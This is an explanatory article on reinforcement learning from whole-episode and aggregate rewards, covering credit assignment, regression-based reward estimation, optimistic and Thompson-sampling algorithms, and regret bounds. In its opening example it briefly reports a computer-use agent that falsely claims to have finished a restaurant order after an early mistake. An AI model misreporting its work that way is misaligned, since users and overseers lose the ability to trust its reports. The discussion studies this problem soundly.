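# Learning from episode-level and aggregate reward feedback

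## What does it mean to score a whole episode instead of each step?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to choose actions by trial and error, using numerical rewards. Textbook methods assume that the agent receives a reward after every action. With episode-level feedback, the agent instead takes many steps, and its overseer gives one score for the entire run. Aggregate feedback is a broader term that also covers a single score for a group of steps. In both cases, the score alone doesn't show which steps were responsible for it.

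*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents a run in which a user asks an AI agent to place his usual order with the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent fails to open the order history at step 3 and bases everything it does afterwards on that mistake. The error surfaces only at step 43, when the agent falsely reports that it has finished. An expert who reads this log and marks it "fail" is right, but the agent can't learn from that mark that the trouble began at step 3.

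### The basic quantities

The theory models the agent's task as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the agent's action.

- A state $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$. For a computer-use agent it is everything open or stored on the machine.
- An action $a_h$ is what the agent does in that state, such as a click or a typed command.
- A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, $a_h = \pi(s_h, h)$. Many agents choose at random, with probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$.
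- An episode, or trajectory, is one complete run: $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$.
- The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in the episode.
- The return is the sum of the step rewards, $R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)$.
- The value of a state is the reward the policy can expect from there to the end: $V_h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r(s_t, a_t) \mid s_h = s\right]$.
- The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average from the same state: $A_h^\pi(s,a) = Q_h^\pi(s,a) - V_h^\pi(s)$. Here $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards.
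- Regret is the total reward lost over $K$ episodes, compared with always using the best policy. If every episode starts from the same state $s_1$, it equals $K \cdot V_1^*(s_1) - \sum_{k} V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1)$, where $V^*$ is the best policy's value and $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent used in episode $k$.

Suppose an ordering agent earns an average reward of 0.6 starting from the restaurant's home page, and 0.9 if it opens the order history first. Opening the history has an advantage of 0.3. An agent that receives a reward after every step can estimate these numbers fairly directly, but an agent that receives one score per episode has to estimate them by comparing whole runs.

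### From a reward per step to a single verdict

Suppose an episode has six steps with true rewards 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. An overseer could report on it in several ways, ordered roughly from most to least informative.

| Feedback | What the learner receives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | One number for every step | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Score per bag | One sum for each group of steps, here pairs | 1, 0, 2 |
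| Noisy total | The return plus some random error | 3.2 |
| Preference | Which of two episodes is better | "better than the other run" |
| Verdict | Pass or fail | "pass" |

Feedback can range from a reward at every step to a single total for the episode. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into $m$ equal bags of steps and give the agent the sum of the rewards in each bag. Setting $m = H$, the number of steps in the episode, recovers ordinary step rewards. Setting $m = 1$ leaves only the total, which is the setting Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. Their total is noisy because each step's reward varies randomly around its mean. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also studies feedback between these extremes, but uses a correctness label every $k$ steps. The learner then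 knows exactly whether the labeled steps are correct but has no direct information about the others, whereas bag scores provide a little information about every step.

Preferences and verdicts give up the number itself. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use the standard Bradley–Terry model of a preference:

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + e^{R(\tau')}}$$

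Under this formula, an episode with return 3 beats one with return 2 about 73% of the time, and an episode with return 30 beats one with return 29 equally often. The probability depends only on the difference in return, so a preference between two terrible episodes can look just like a preference between two good ones.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study learning from a pass-or-fail verdict on each episode, which they call weaker feedback than preferences. That ordering is a little loose, because a verdict shows whether an episode cleared some bar and a preference does not, though the verdict omits how far above or below the bar the episode was. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, Hu and colleagues report 77.7% partial credit and 44.3% full completions for the best agents. A pass-or-fail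 record treats a run that missed one requirement the same as a run that met none. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a compromise in which people grade each episode using a small number of categories, arguing that these are easier to give than real numbers and carry more information than a yes or no. Chatterji and colleagues also don't assume that step rewards underlie the verdict, so it need not depend on a sum of such rewards.

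In all of these settings, the learner still sees every state and action, but not the reward for each step. It needs this record to compare the scores of episodes that share some steps and differ in others. Least-squares estimation can turn these comparisons into estimates of the step rewards.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means finding out which steps caused a good or bad result. This is ambiguous even in the toy episode, where twenty different patterns of step rewards give a total of 3 if each of the six steps earns either 0 or 1. Efroni and colleagues observe that you can compute the total from the step rewards but generally can't recover the step rewards from the total. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, add that the problem is worst over long horizons, where many combinations of actions could have led to the same outcome.

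Episodes have quickly grown longer. A typical task took about 30 tool calls on the original OSWorld benchmark and takes more than 300 on its successor, so one score now covers ten times as many steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running language-model agents, therefore treats credit assignment as the field's central technical problem.

Sometimes an episode fails even though no single step is at fault. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts agent tasks with mathematics, where checking a final answer usually means checking the derivation. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, and every step in the log can still look fine.

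Researchers on language models call whole-episode scoring "outcome supervision" and per-step scoring "process supervision". Jia and colleagues define the two by the form of the data. A record under outcome supervision is $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, R)$, with one number at the end, while a record under process supervision is $(s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, r_H)$, with a number after each step. When a model solves a mathematics problem, outcome supervision scores the final answer and process supervision scores each line of working.

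A "process" score can still be one number for the whole episode rather than a label for each step. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives each run a "process" score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent worked, calculated as the share of points the run earns on a list of sub-goals.

### Why overseers score whole episodes

Efroni and colleagues give two practical reasons for scoring a whole episode instead of each step. First, scoring each step is tedious. To train a self-driving car this way, a person would have to assign a real number to every state and action, and might refuse or take too long to be useful. Second, asking people for ratings too often changes the ratings they give. A company that wants to improve a multi-page interface could ask its users to rate every screen, but users who face constant questions lose patience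 and rate the interface lower.

Recent research on agents shows how much work it takes to label every step. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps in total, or about 35 steps for each verdict. The paper describes fully manual annotation as prohibitively expensive, so a language model drafted the labels and human annotators checked and finalised them.

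Step labels are also less reliable, at least for identifying where a run went wrong. In CUA-Recovery, pairs of annotators agreed 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the agent, on whether a run had completed its task. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to find the earliest decisive error in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. Two annotators of the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. The comparison is not controlled, because the two projects used different tasks, but the gap is very large. *Failure as a Process* reports much better agreement on its labels (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.78 to 0.94), but its annotators started from a model's draft, which probably made their answers more similar.

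In other cases, there is little choice but to score the whole episode. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a robot that folds clothes. Nobody knows how to write a useful reward for each movement of the arm, but anyone can check whether the clothes ended up folded. Chen and colleagues point out that in a clinical trial, the patient's outcome can be observed only after the full course of treatment. The overseer therefore cannot score each dose separately.

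Sometimes a bag of steps is the natural unit to score. Du and colleagues suggest splitting a drive into manoeuvres, such as passing an intersection or parking, because a rater can concentrate on one manoeuvre more easily than on a single turn of the wheel or an entire journey.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about whether episode scores are "enough" often run together three different questions.

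An agent can often learn to behave well from episode totals alone. Jia and colleagues prove that learning from logged episodes with only totals is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the horizon, provided the logged data covers the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Learning from totals can be much harder when the agent has to gather its own data. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem, with a nonlinear reward that depends on $d$ unknown numbers, in which learning from whole-episode scores requires a number of episodes exponential in $d$. With step rewards, about $d^2$ episodes are enough for a fixed accuracy.

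In general, you can't recover the step rewards from episode scores, but an agent can learn to behave well without them. Suppose the reward for every first step goes up by 0.3 and the reward for every second step goes down by 0.3. Every total stays the same, so you couldn't detect the change from any number of episode scores, and the best policy stays the same too. Jia and colleagues' guarantee similarly bounds the error in a policy's expected return, while errors on single steps may be large and cancel in the sum. They also prove that an agent can train on the advantages of any policy, in place of the true step rewards, and still reach the best policy. An agent trained on estimated step rewards can therefore perform very well even when those estimates are a poor guide to which step went wrong.

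A good result is only indirect evidence that each step is sound, and the strength of that evidence depends on the task. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check the reasoning of language models that answered questions from supplied documents. Of the solutions with at least one step that the documents did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The researchers deliberately chose cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so the rate in ordinary use may differ.

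*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports more favourable results for formal logic. In an audit of 1,768 runs with correct answers from a model trained on final answers alone, 94.6% of the asserted steps were valid, against 98.2% for a model trained directly on correct proofs. The 94.6% figure is impressive for a model that was never rewarded for a valid step, but at about 50 assertions per run, an average correct solution still contains between two and three invalid ones.

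Chance explains part of the difference between tasks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that correct answers with invalid reasoning are very rare in mathematics, where a bad argument seldom leads to the right answer. They are common when a model has to choose the better of two responses, because a guess is right half the time.

An agent that acts in the world can also work well and still fail. For example, it may find the right product and then meet a login wall it has no password for. Rosset and colleagues count that as good execution and a failed outcome. Their human annotators agreed less about execution (kappa of 0.36 to 0.45) than about outcomes (0.53 to 0.57), so even a direct check of how well an agent worked is noisy.

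## How can an agent learn when it sees only the total of each episode?

An episode total is one equation with many unknowns. The agent knows which steps it took, so it knows which rewards went into the total and how many times each was counted. With enough varied episodes, it can work out nearly everything about those rewards, much as you could work out a shop's prices from a pile of receipts that list the items but show only the amount paid. Efroni and colleagues build their algorithms on this idea.

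### From totals to estimated step rewards

Call each combination of a state and an action a step type, and let $n$ be the number of step types. Efroni and colleagues assume that each type has a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, wherever in the episode it occurs. The vector $r$ lists these $n$ unknown averages. A second vector, $\hat d_k$, lists how many times episode $k$ included each step type, so its entries add up to the horizon $H$. The total of episode $k$ is then

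$$\hat V_k = \hat d_k^\top r + \text{noise}.$$

This is an ordinary linear regression. The agent looks for the rewards that best reproduce all the totals so far:

$$\hat r_k = \arg\min_{r} \; \sum_{l=1}^{k} \left(\hat d_l^\top r - \hat V_l\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2$$

The sum penalises rewards that don't fit the observed totals. The last term, the regulariser, pulls the estimates towards zero and guarantees a single solution even when the agent has seen fewer episodes than there are step types. That solution is $\hat r_k = \Sigma_k^{-1} Y_k$, with $\Sigma_k = \lambda I + \sum_l \hat d_l \hat d_l^\top$ and $Y_k = \sum_l \hat d_l \hat V_l$. The matrix $\Sigma_k$ records which combinations of steps the agent has tried.

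### When the totals leave a gap

Suppose there are three step types, A, B and C, with true rewards 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and the totals have no noise. The agent has completed three episodes of three steps each.

| Episode | Visits to A, B, C | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AAB | 2, 1, 0 | 1.1 |
| ABC | 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 |
| BCC | 0, 1, 2 | 1.7 |

The three equations don't determine the three unknown rewards, because one equation is redundant. The visit counts of AAB and BCC add up to twice those of ABC, and their totals add up to twice ABC's total. As a result, the rewards $(0.2+t,\ 0.7-2t,\ 0.5+t)$ fit all three episodes equally well for any $t$. Since rewards must lie between 0 and 1, $t$ can be anything from −0.15 to 0.35.

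The value of ABC is 1.4 whatever $t$ is, because the changes cancel. The value of BBB is $2.1 - 6t$, which could be anything from 0 to 3, the entire range possible for a three-step episode. So the agent has learned nothing about the value of BBB, even though B appeared in every episode it ran.

A single run of AAA would determine all three rewards, which repeating the same three episodes can't do. A total of 0.6 means that A is worth 0.2, so $t$ is 0 and the other two rewards follow. If the totals were noisy, BBB would be a better test than AAA, because any change in $t$ changes BBB's total twice as much.

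An agent that trusts its estimates may never run the test. With a very small $\lambda$, least squares picks the smallest reward vector that fits the data, here about (0.32, 0.47, 0.62), which wrongly ranks C above B. Suppose the agent can choose only between BCC and BBB. It estimates their values at 1.7 and 1.4, so it repeats BCC forever and earns 0.4 less each time than it would from BBB. Every new total matches its prediction exactly, so the agent has no reason to switch.

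The agent therefore has to choose episodes partly for what it can learn from them. One approach is to plan the informative episodes in advance. Du and colleagues begin with a batch of episodes designed to strengthen $\Sigma$ in its weakest direction (to maximise its smallest eigenvalue), and only then favour episodes that look good. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to human comparisons of episodes. Its algorithm collects exploratory episodes before requesting any human feedback, which reduces how much feedback it needs.

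However, the agent only needs to close the gaps in its knowledge that affect the value of some policy. It can always do this by running that policy enough times, a fact the optimistic algorithm relies on.

### Policies as options in a linear bandit

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one option from a set and sees a noisy reward for it. In a linear bandit, each option is a vector, and its average reward is the dot product of that vector and an unknown vector shared by all the options. The learner can therefore use the rewards from one option to help estimate the rewards of others.

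Learning from totals has this form, with each policy $\pi$ as an option. The policy's vector $d_\pi$ contains the visit counts it produces on average, and the shared unknown is $r$, so the policy's value is $V^\pi = d_\pi^\top r$. If the agent knows the dynamics of its environment (the probability of each next state after each action), it can calculate $d_\pi$ for any policy without running it.

Different policies share the same unknown rewards, so an agent can have far fewer rewards to estimate than policies to choose from. A small problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps has only 40 unknown rewards but $4^{50}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{30}$, which is too many to try one by one. Even bandit algorithms that exploit the linear structure can struggle if they need to go through a list of policies. Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial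 Losses in Episodic MDPs*, point out that it is generally unclear whether such algorithms can run efficiently in this setting.

Efroni and colleagues make one change to the standard linear bandit algorithm. They fit the regression to the actual visit counts $\hat d_k$ from the log instead of the chosen option's vector of expected visit counts, $d_\pi$. Suppose a policy leads to ABC half the time and BCC half the time, so that its average total is 1.55. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics might think the split is 80 to 20. A regression on expected counts would then pair visits worth 1.46 on average with totals that average 1.55, and more data from this policy would not remove the mismatch as long as the belief stayed wrong. With actual counts, each total is paired with the steps that produced it, so an error about the dynamics doesn't distort the reward estimates.

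Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, study an agent that sees the total but has no log of the states it visited. They prove that its regret must grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case, even with only two possible states at each step. When the agent has the log, the regret bounds are polynomial.

### Choosing episodes by optimism

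The first algorithm of Efroni and colleagues assumes known dynamics and adapts a linear bandit method, OFUL ("optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits"). Before each episode, the agent judges each policy by the highest value it could plausibly have and picks the policy for which that value is largest.

1. The agent estimates the rewards $\hat r_{k-1}$ by least squares from all earlier episodes.
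2. For each policy, it calculates a width, $w(\pi) = \sqrt{d_\pi^\top \Sigma_{k-1}^{-1} d_\pi}$. The width is small if earlier episodes contained similar combinations of steps, and large if they didn't.
3. It multiplies the width by a factor $l_{k-1}$ to get the confidence bonus. The factor is large enough that, with high probability, the true value of every policy lies within one bonus of its estimate.
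4. It runs the policy with the highest sum of estimated value and bonus, $d_\pi^\top \hat r_{k-1} + l_{k-1}\, w(\pi)$.
5. It adds the new visit counts and total to $\Sigma$ and $Y$.

The factor in step 3 is

$$l_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\, n H \log\frac{1 + kH^2/\lambda}{\delta/10}} + \sqrt{\lambda n},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability with which the whole guarantee may fail. The first term allows for noise in the totals, and the second for the pull of the regulariser towards zero. The formula relies on a result about least squares when data arrive one at a time, which *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) derives for bandit problems. An ordinary confidence interval wouldn't do, because the agent's earlier results influence which episodes it runs next.

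In the example with A, B and C, the paper's choice of $\lambda = H = 3$ gives widths of 0.5 for ABC, 0.73 for AAB and BCC, and 1.5 for BBB. The estimates also shrink, to 1.22 for BCC and 1.05 for BBB. With $\delta = 0.1$, the factor $l$ is about 6.9, so BBB scores 11.5 and BCC scores 6.3. The agent runs BBB and discovers that it is worth 2.1. An episode can't be worth more than 3, so the score of 11.5 shows how conservative the theory's constants are. But the agent would have chosen BBB with any factor above about 0.22.

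Optimism keeps regret low when the confidence bounds hold. The chosen policy's score is then at least as high as the best policy's value, and the chosen policy's true value is at most two bonuses below that score. The loss in any episode is therefore at most $2\, l_{k-1}\, w(\pi_k)$, so the agent can lose a lot only when it runs a policy with a large width. Running such a policy shrinks its width. For example, one run of BBB reduces it from 1.5 to 0.83.

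The widths of all $K$ episodes therefore add up to at most about $\sqrt{nHK}$, ignoring logarithms. Multiplying this by the factor $l$, which is about $\sqrt{nH}$, gives a regret of about $nH\sqrt{K}$. The standard bandit proof doesn't apply directly, because the bonus uses expected visit counts whereas $\Sigma$ accumulates actual ones. Efroni and colleagues add one new step, showing that the width of the average visit counts is never more than the average width of the actual ones.

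### Why optimism is hard to compute, and what Thompson sampling does instead

Step 4 of the algorithm is very hard to carry out. Planning algorithms normally avoid checking every policy by using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state. This works because a policy's value is a sum of contributions from single steps, but the confidence bonus isn't such a sum.

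This is because the uncertainty that a step adds depends on all the other steps in the episode. In the example, a single visit to A, B or C has a width of 0.39, 0.5 or 0.39 on its own. These add up to 1.29, but the width of ABC is only 0.5, because the agent has seen that combination and the errors in its three estimates largely cancel. The agent must therefore maximise a convex function over the set of possible visit counts, which is NP-hard in general, so no fast method for all cases is likely to exist. Du and colleagues had the same difficulty with their optimistic algorithms for totals, and tested them on a problem with just three states and five actions.

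Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with random noise. Before each episode, the agent adds a random vector $\xi_k$ to the estimated rewards $\hat r_{k-1}$. It draws $\xi_k$ from a normal distribution with covariance $v_k^2\, \Sigma_{k-1}^{-1}$, where $v_k$ sets the amount of noise. It then plans as if $\hat r_{k-1} + \xi_k$ were the true rewards. The sum assigns one reward to each step type, so dynamic programming works again.

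The noise still depends on what the agent knows about whole episodes. In the example, the random change to the value of BBB is typically three times as large as the change to ABC, because the draws tend to raise B while lowering A and C, or the reverse. Eventually, a draw makes BBB look best and the agent tries it. Efroni and colleagues prove that each draw has at least a 12% chance of overestimating the value of the best policy, as long as the confidence bounds hold. The agent is therefore not optimistic in every episode, but it is optimistic often enough to keep exploring. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

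If the dynamics are also unknown, the agent estimates them by counting how often each action led to each next state. The algorithm, UCBVI-TS, handles uncertainty about the rewards with randomness and uncertainty about the dynamics with optimism. It adds a bonus of about $H/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to the reward of each step type, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits so far, to encourage the agent to visit unfamiliar steps. The bonus can be a sum over steps because the agent sees every transition separately, even though it sees only the total reward.

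Its slowest operation is generating the noise, which takes about $n^3$ calculations per episode. That is trivial for 40 step types, but 10,000 step types require about a trillion calculations. A final variant updates $\Sigma$ only when its determinant has grown by a factor of $1+C$, where $C$ is a number the designer chooses. For the problem with 40 step types and 5 steps, setting $C = 1$ results in fewer than 700 updates in a million episodes.

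A table with one reward per step type is a serious limitation when steps rarely repeat. An agent that uses a computer, for example, may never see exactly the same screen twice. If no two episodes share a step type, the regression cannot use one episode to learn about another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, instead describe each step by a fixed list of numerical features. The regression then uses the sum of the features over an episode in place of visit counts, and estimates one weight per feature. Liu, Wang and colleagues face the same obstacle with bonuses, and they also avoid it by drawing the reward weights at random several times and acting on the most optimistic draw. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) extends feature-based learning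 from totals to losses that an adversary can change between episodes. A neural network can also replace the linear model, but usually without guarantees like these.

### The regret bounds

The table gives the regret bounds that Efroni and colleagues prove, without constants and logarithms. The bounds hold with high probability and assume that there are at least as many step types as steps in an episode ($n \ge H$).

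| Algorithm | Dynamics | Work per episode | Regret after $K$ episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (OFUL) | Known | NP-hard in general | $nH\sqrt{K}$ |
| Thompson sampling | Known | $n^3 + nSH$ | $n^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$ |
| UCBVI-TS | Learned | $n^3 + nSH$ | $n^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{SK}$ |
| UCBVI-TS with rare updates | Learned | $n^2 + nSH$ on average, once $K$ is large | $n^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}\,(\sqrt{SH}+\sqrt{C})$ |

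Here $S$ is the number of states and $n$ is the number of step types, which equals $S$ times the number of actions (written $SA$ in the paper). As before, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $C$ sets how rarely the last algorithm updates $\Sigma$.

All four bounds grow with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The agent needs four times as many episodes to halve that average.

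The other factors matter a great deal in practice. An agent that learns nothing can lose at most $H$ per episode, or $HK$ in total, so a bound is informative only once it falls below $HK$. For the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, and still ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes 1,600 episodes for the optimistic algorithm, 64,000 for Thompson sampling and 3.2 million for UCBVI-TS. These are worst-case guarantees, and an agent may learn much faster on a typical problem. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later proved a tighter bound of about $\sqrt{nH^3K}$ for unknown dynamics.

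### Policy gradients and the problem of exploration

An agent can also learn from totals without estimating any step rewards. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in whatever direction increases its expected return. The best-known version, REINFORCE, uses the identity

$$\nabla V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\right) R(\tau)\right].$$

The first factor is the direction that would make the actions in the episode more likely. The second is the episode's return, the only place where reward appears. The agent can therefore run an episode, multiply the two factors and take a small step in the resulting direction. Every action in the episode gets the same multiplier, whether it helped or not. Useful actions turn up more often in episodes with high returns, so over many episodes the average update favours them. The method doesn't need a model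 of the dynamics, and the identity holds even if the return isn't a sum of step rewards.

REINFORCE, however, has no counterpart to the confidence bonus. It learns only from episodes that its current policy produces, so if all of those score zero, the estimated gradient is zero too.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows how small the gradient can be, using a chain of $H+2$ states in which only the far end gives a reward. Each state along the way offers four actions, and the agent has to keep choosing the right one to reach the end. If the policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the size of the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For $H = 100$, this bound is about $10^{-12}$, although the policy's value is more than 12 below the best possible. The result concerns the exact gradient, so the gradient would be almost zero even for an agent that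 could average over infinitely many episodes.

The chain would be just as hard for an agent that saw each reward separately as for one that saw only the total, because every step before the end has a reward of zero. According to the same paper, algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

Efroni and colleagues conjecture that REINFORCE with an added exploration bonus would also need only polynomially many episodes. Liu and colleagues credit Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) with related algorithms that learn from totals by improving the policy directly and achieve near-optimal regret when the dynamics are known. That result is encouraging but doesn't settle the conjecture for REINFORCE.

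## How much more data does a total require than step rewards?

How much more data a total requires depends largely on how noisy it is. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps, and at each step the agent chooses between two actions that don't affect later states. Each action has an average reward between 0 and 1. The agent must use a log of episodes with random actions to find a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

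To get that close overall, the learner has to compare the two actions at each step to within about $\varepsilon/H$. If it receives every step reward, with a random error of up to about 1, this takes about $(H/\varepsilon)^2$ episodes, and each episode helps with all the steps. If it receives only totals, it has to detect the effect of one step against the random error in the whole score, and the number of episodes needed grows with the square of that error.

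| What the log contains | Typical random error | Episodes needed | $H = 100$, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for each step | 1 per step | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |
| A total with independent errors | $\sqrt{H}$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 million |
| A total with errors as large as the return | $H$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 million |

These figures are orders of magnitude and omit constants. Independent errors partly cancel, so 100 errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10 rather than 100. The last row describes errors that affect the whole episode, such as when a rater in a bad mood takes 40 points off everything. With no random error, 101 suitably varied episodes would be enough to solve for all 100 differences exactly.

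### Learning online from totals

An adversary can make totals as uninformative as those in the last row of the table. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) studies an agent that knows the dynamics but faces losses that an adversary may change before every episode. Each step's loss is between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the sum over the episode. Its regret is its extra loss compared with the best single policy in hindsight.

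When the learner sees only the total loss of each episode, it can achieve a regret of about $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithms, as long as $SA$ is at least $H^2$. With step losses, the best possible regret is about $H\sqrt{SAK}$. Because the regret from totals is $H$ times larger, the learner needs $H^2$ times as many episodes to reach the same average loss, or 10,000 times as many for $H = 100$.

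Their hard case resembles the example above. The agent starts each episode in a random one of $S$ states and stays there. Every step is a separate choice among $A$ actions, and the agent sees only the sum of the losses. An earlier result on playing $H$ bandits at once gives a regret of at least about $H^2\sqrt{AK'}$ after $K'$ episodes in one state. Each state gets about $K/S$ episodes, so the total regret over the $S$ states is at least about $S \cdot H^2\sqrt{AK/S} = H^2\sqrt{SAK}$.

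The algorithm itself compares single actions without estimating any step losses. The usual way to compare actions is by their $Q$-values, the expected loss from that step onwards, but a total also includes everything the agent lost earlier. Lancewicki and Mansour therefore replace $Q$ with a $U$-function, the expected loss of the whole episode given that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$:

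$$U_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \ell_t(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_h = s,\ a_h = a\right]$$

Suppose an agent loses 2 points on average before it reaches a checkout page, where one button loses 1 more point and another loses 3 more. The $Q$-values are 1 and 3, and the $U$-values are 3 and 5. Both pairs differ by 2, because a choice at the checkout can't change what happened before it.

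To estimate $U_h(s,a)$, the agent takes the total loss of each episode that visited $(s,a)$ at step $h$ and divides it by the probability of that visit. It records zero for all other episodes, so that the average is correct. It then makes actions with low estimated losses more likely, with a bonus for rarely visited states. Losses from earlier steps add noise to the estimates, but the best known bound for this type of algorithm (policy optimisation) with step losses is also $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$. The better bound of $H\sqrt{SAK}$ comes from a different family of methods.

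If the agent also has to learn the dynamics, Lancewicki and Mansour's bound is $H^3S\sqrt{AK}$, compared with $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ for the best method with step losses. The best possible rate is an open problem for both types of feedback.

Learning from totals requires much less extra data when rewards vary at random and independently. For large $K$, Zhang and colleagues prove a regret of $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ for totals, which has the same order as the best possible regret with step rewards. Zamir, Boone and colleagues recently achieved that optimum for step rewards without extra logarithmic factors, also for large $K$, in *Closing the Log Gap* (2026). So in the long run, the regret of an agent that sees only totals is worse by at most logarithmic factors than that of an agent that sees step rewards.

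The simple example suggests why. An agent that has to learn unknown dynamics may need about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes even if it sees every reward. Learning the rewards from totals with independent errors also takes about that many, so it is no harder than a task the agent already faces. Ito and colleagues give algorithms whose regret grows only logarithmically with $K$ for random losses and with $\sqrt{K}$ for adversarial ones, and the agent doesn't have to know in advance which kind it faces.

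Learning from totals can take even less data if a step type earns the same average reward whenever it occurs. Liu and colleagues describe each step by $d$ features, and assume that the dynamics are known and that rewards are linear in the features. They prove upper and lower bounds of about $d\sqrt{HK}$, whether the agent gets one sum per episode or a reward at every step. The episode BBB from the earlier example shows how this is possible. Its total has $\sqrt{3}$ times the random error of a single reward, but it counts B three times, so dividing it by 3 gives as good an estimate of B as averaging three separate rewards.

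### Totals in large state spaces

*Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to extend learning from totals to linear MDPs, in which $d$ known features determine both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state.

Like Liu and colleagues' algorithm, their main algorithm adds random noise to the estimated reward weights several times and follows the most optimistic result. About $\log(K/\delta)$ draws are enough. Efroni and colleagues prove that each draw in their own algorithm has a 12% chance of being optimistic. At that rate, 36 draws would include at least one optimistic draw with 99% probability.

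Planning is also difficult because errors in the estimated dynamics can make values grow exponentially over a long horizon. Standard algorithms prevent this by capping values between 0 and $H$. Such a tight cap would cut off the noise at some steps but not others, so the errors at different steps would no longer cancel in the total. Cassel and colleagues instead use a much looser cap that is symmetric around zero.

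The regret bound proved for totals is about $\sqrt{d^5H^7K}$. The best rate with step rewards is about $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, according to *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. For $d = 10$ and $H = 100$, the bound for totals is more than 300,000 times larger, though much of that gap may come from the proof.

Liu and colleagues later proved a smaller bound of about $d^{5/2}H^2\sqrt{K}$ for unknown dynamics. The two bounds are not directly comparable because Liu and colleagues assume that the reward weights stay the same throughout the episode.

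### Coverage in logged data

An agent that learns offline has a fixed log of episodes and can't run new ones. It can only evaluate a policy if the log contains enough of what that policy would do, and there are two ways to measure this:

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{log}}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\text{log}}(\tau)}$$

State-action coverage, $C_{\text{sa}}$, compares how often each state-action pair occurs at each step under the policy and in the log. Trajectory coverage, $C_{\text{traj}}$, makes the same comparison for complete episodes. Small values mean good coverage.

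$C_{\text{traj}}$ can be far larger than $C_{\text{sa}}$. In the example with two actions per step, a log of random choices contains each of the best policy's actions in half of its episodes, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. But it contains the best policy's complete sequence in only one of every $2^H$ episodes on average, so $C_{\text{traj}} = 2^H$, which is about $10^{30}$ for $H = 100$.

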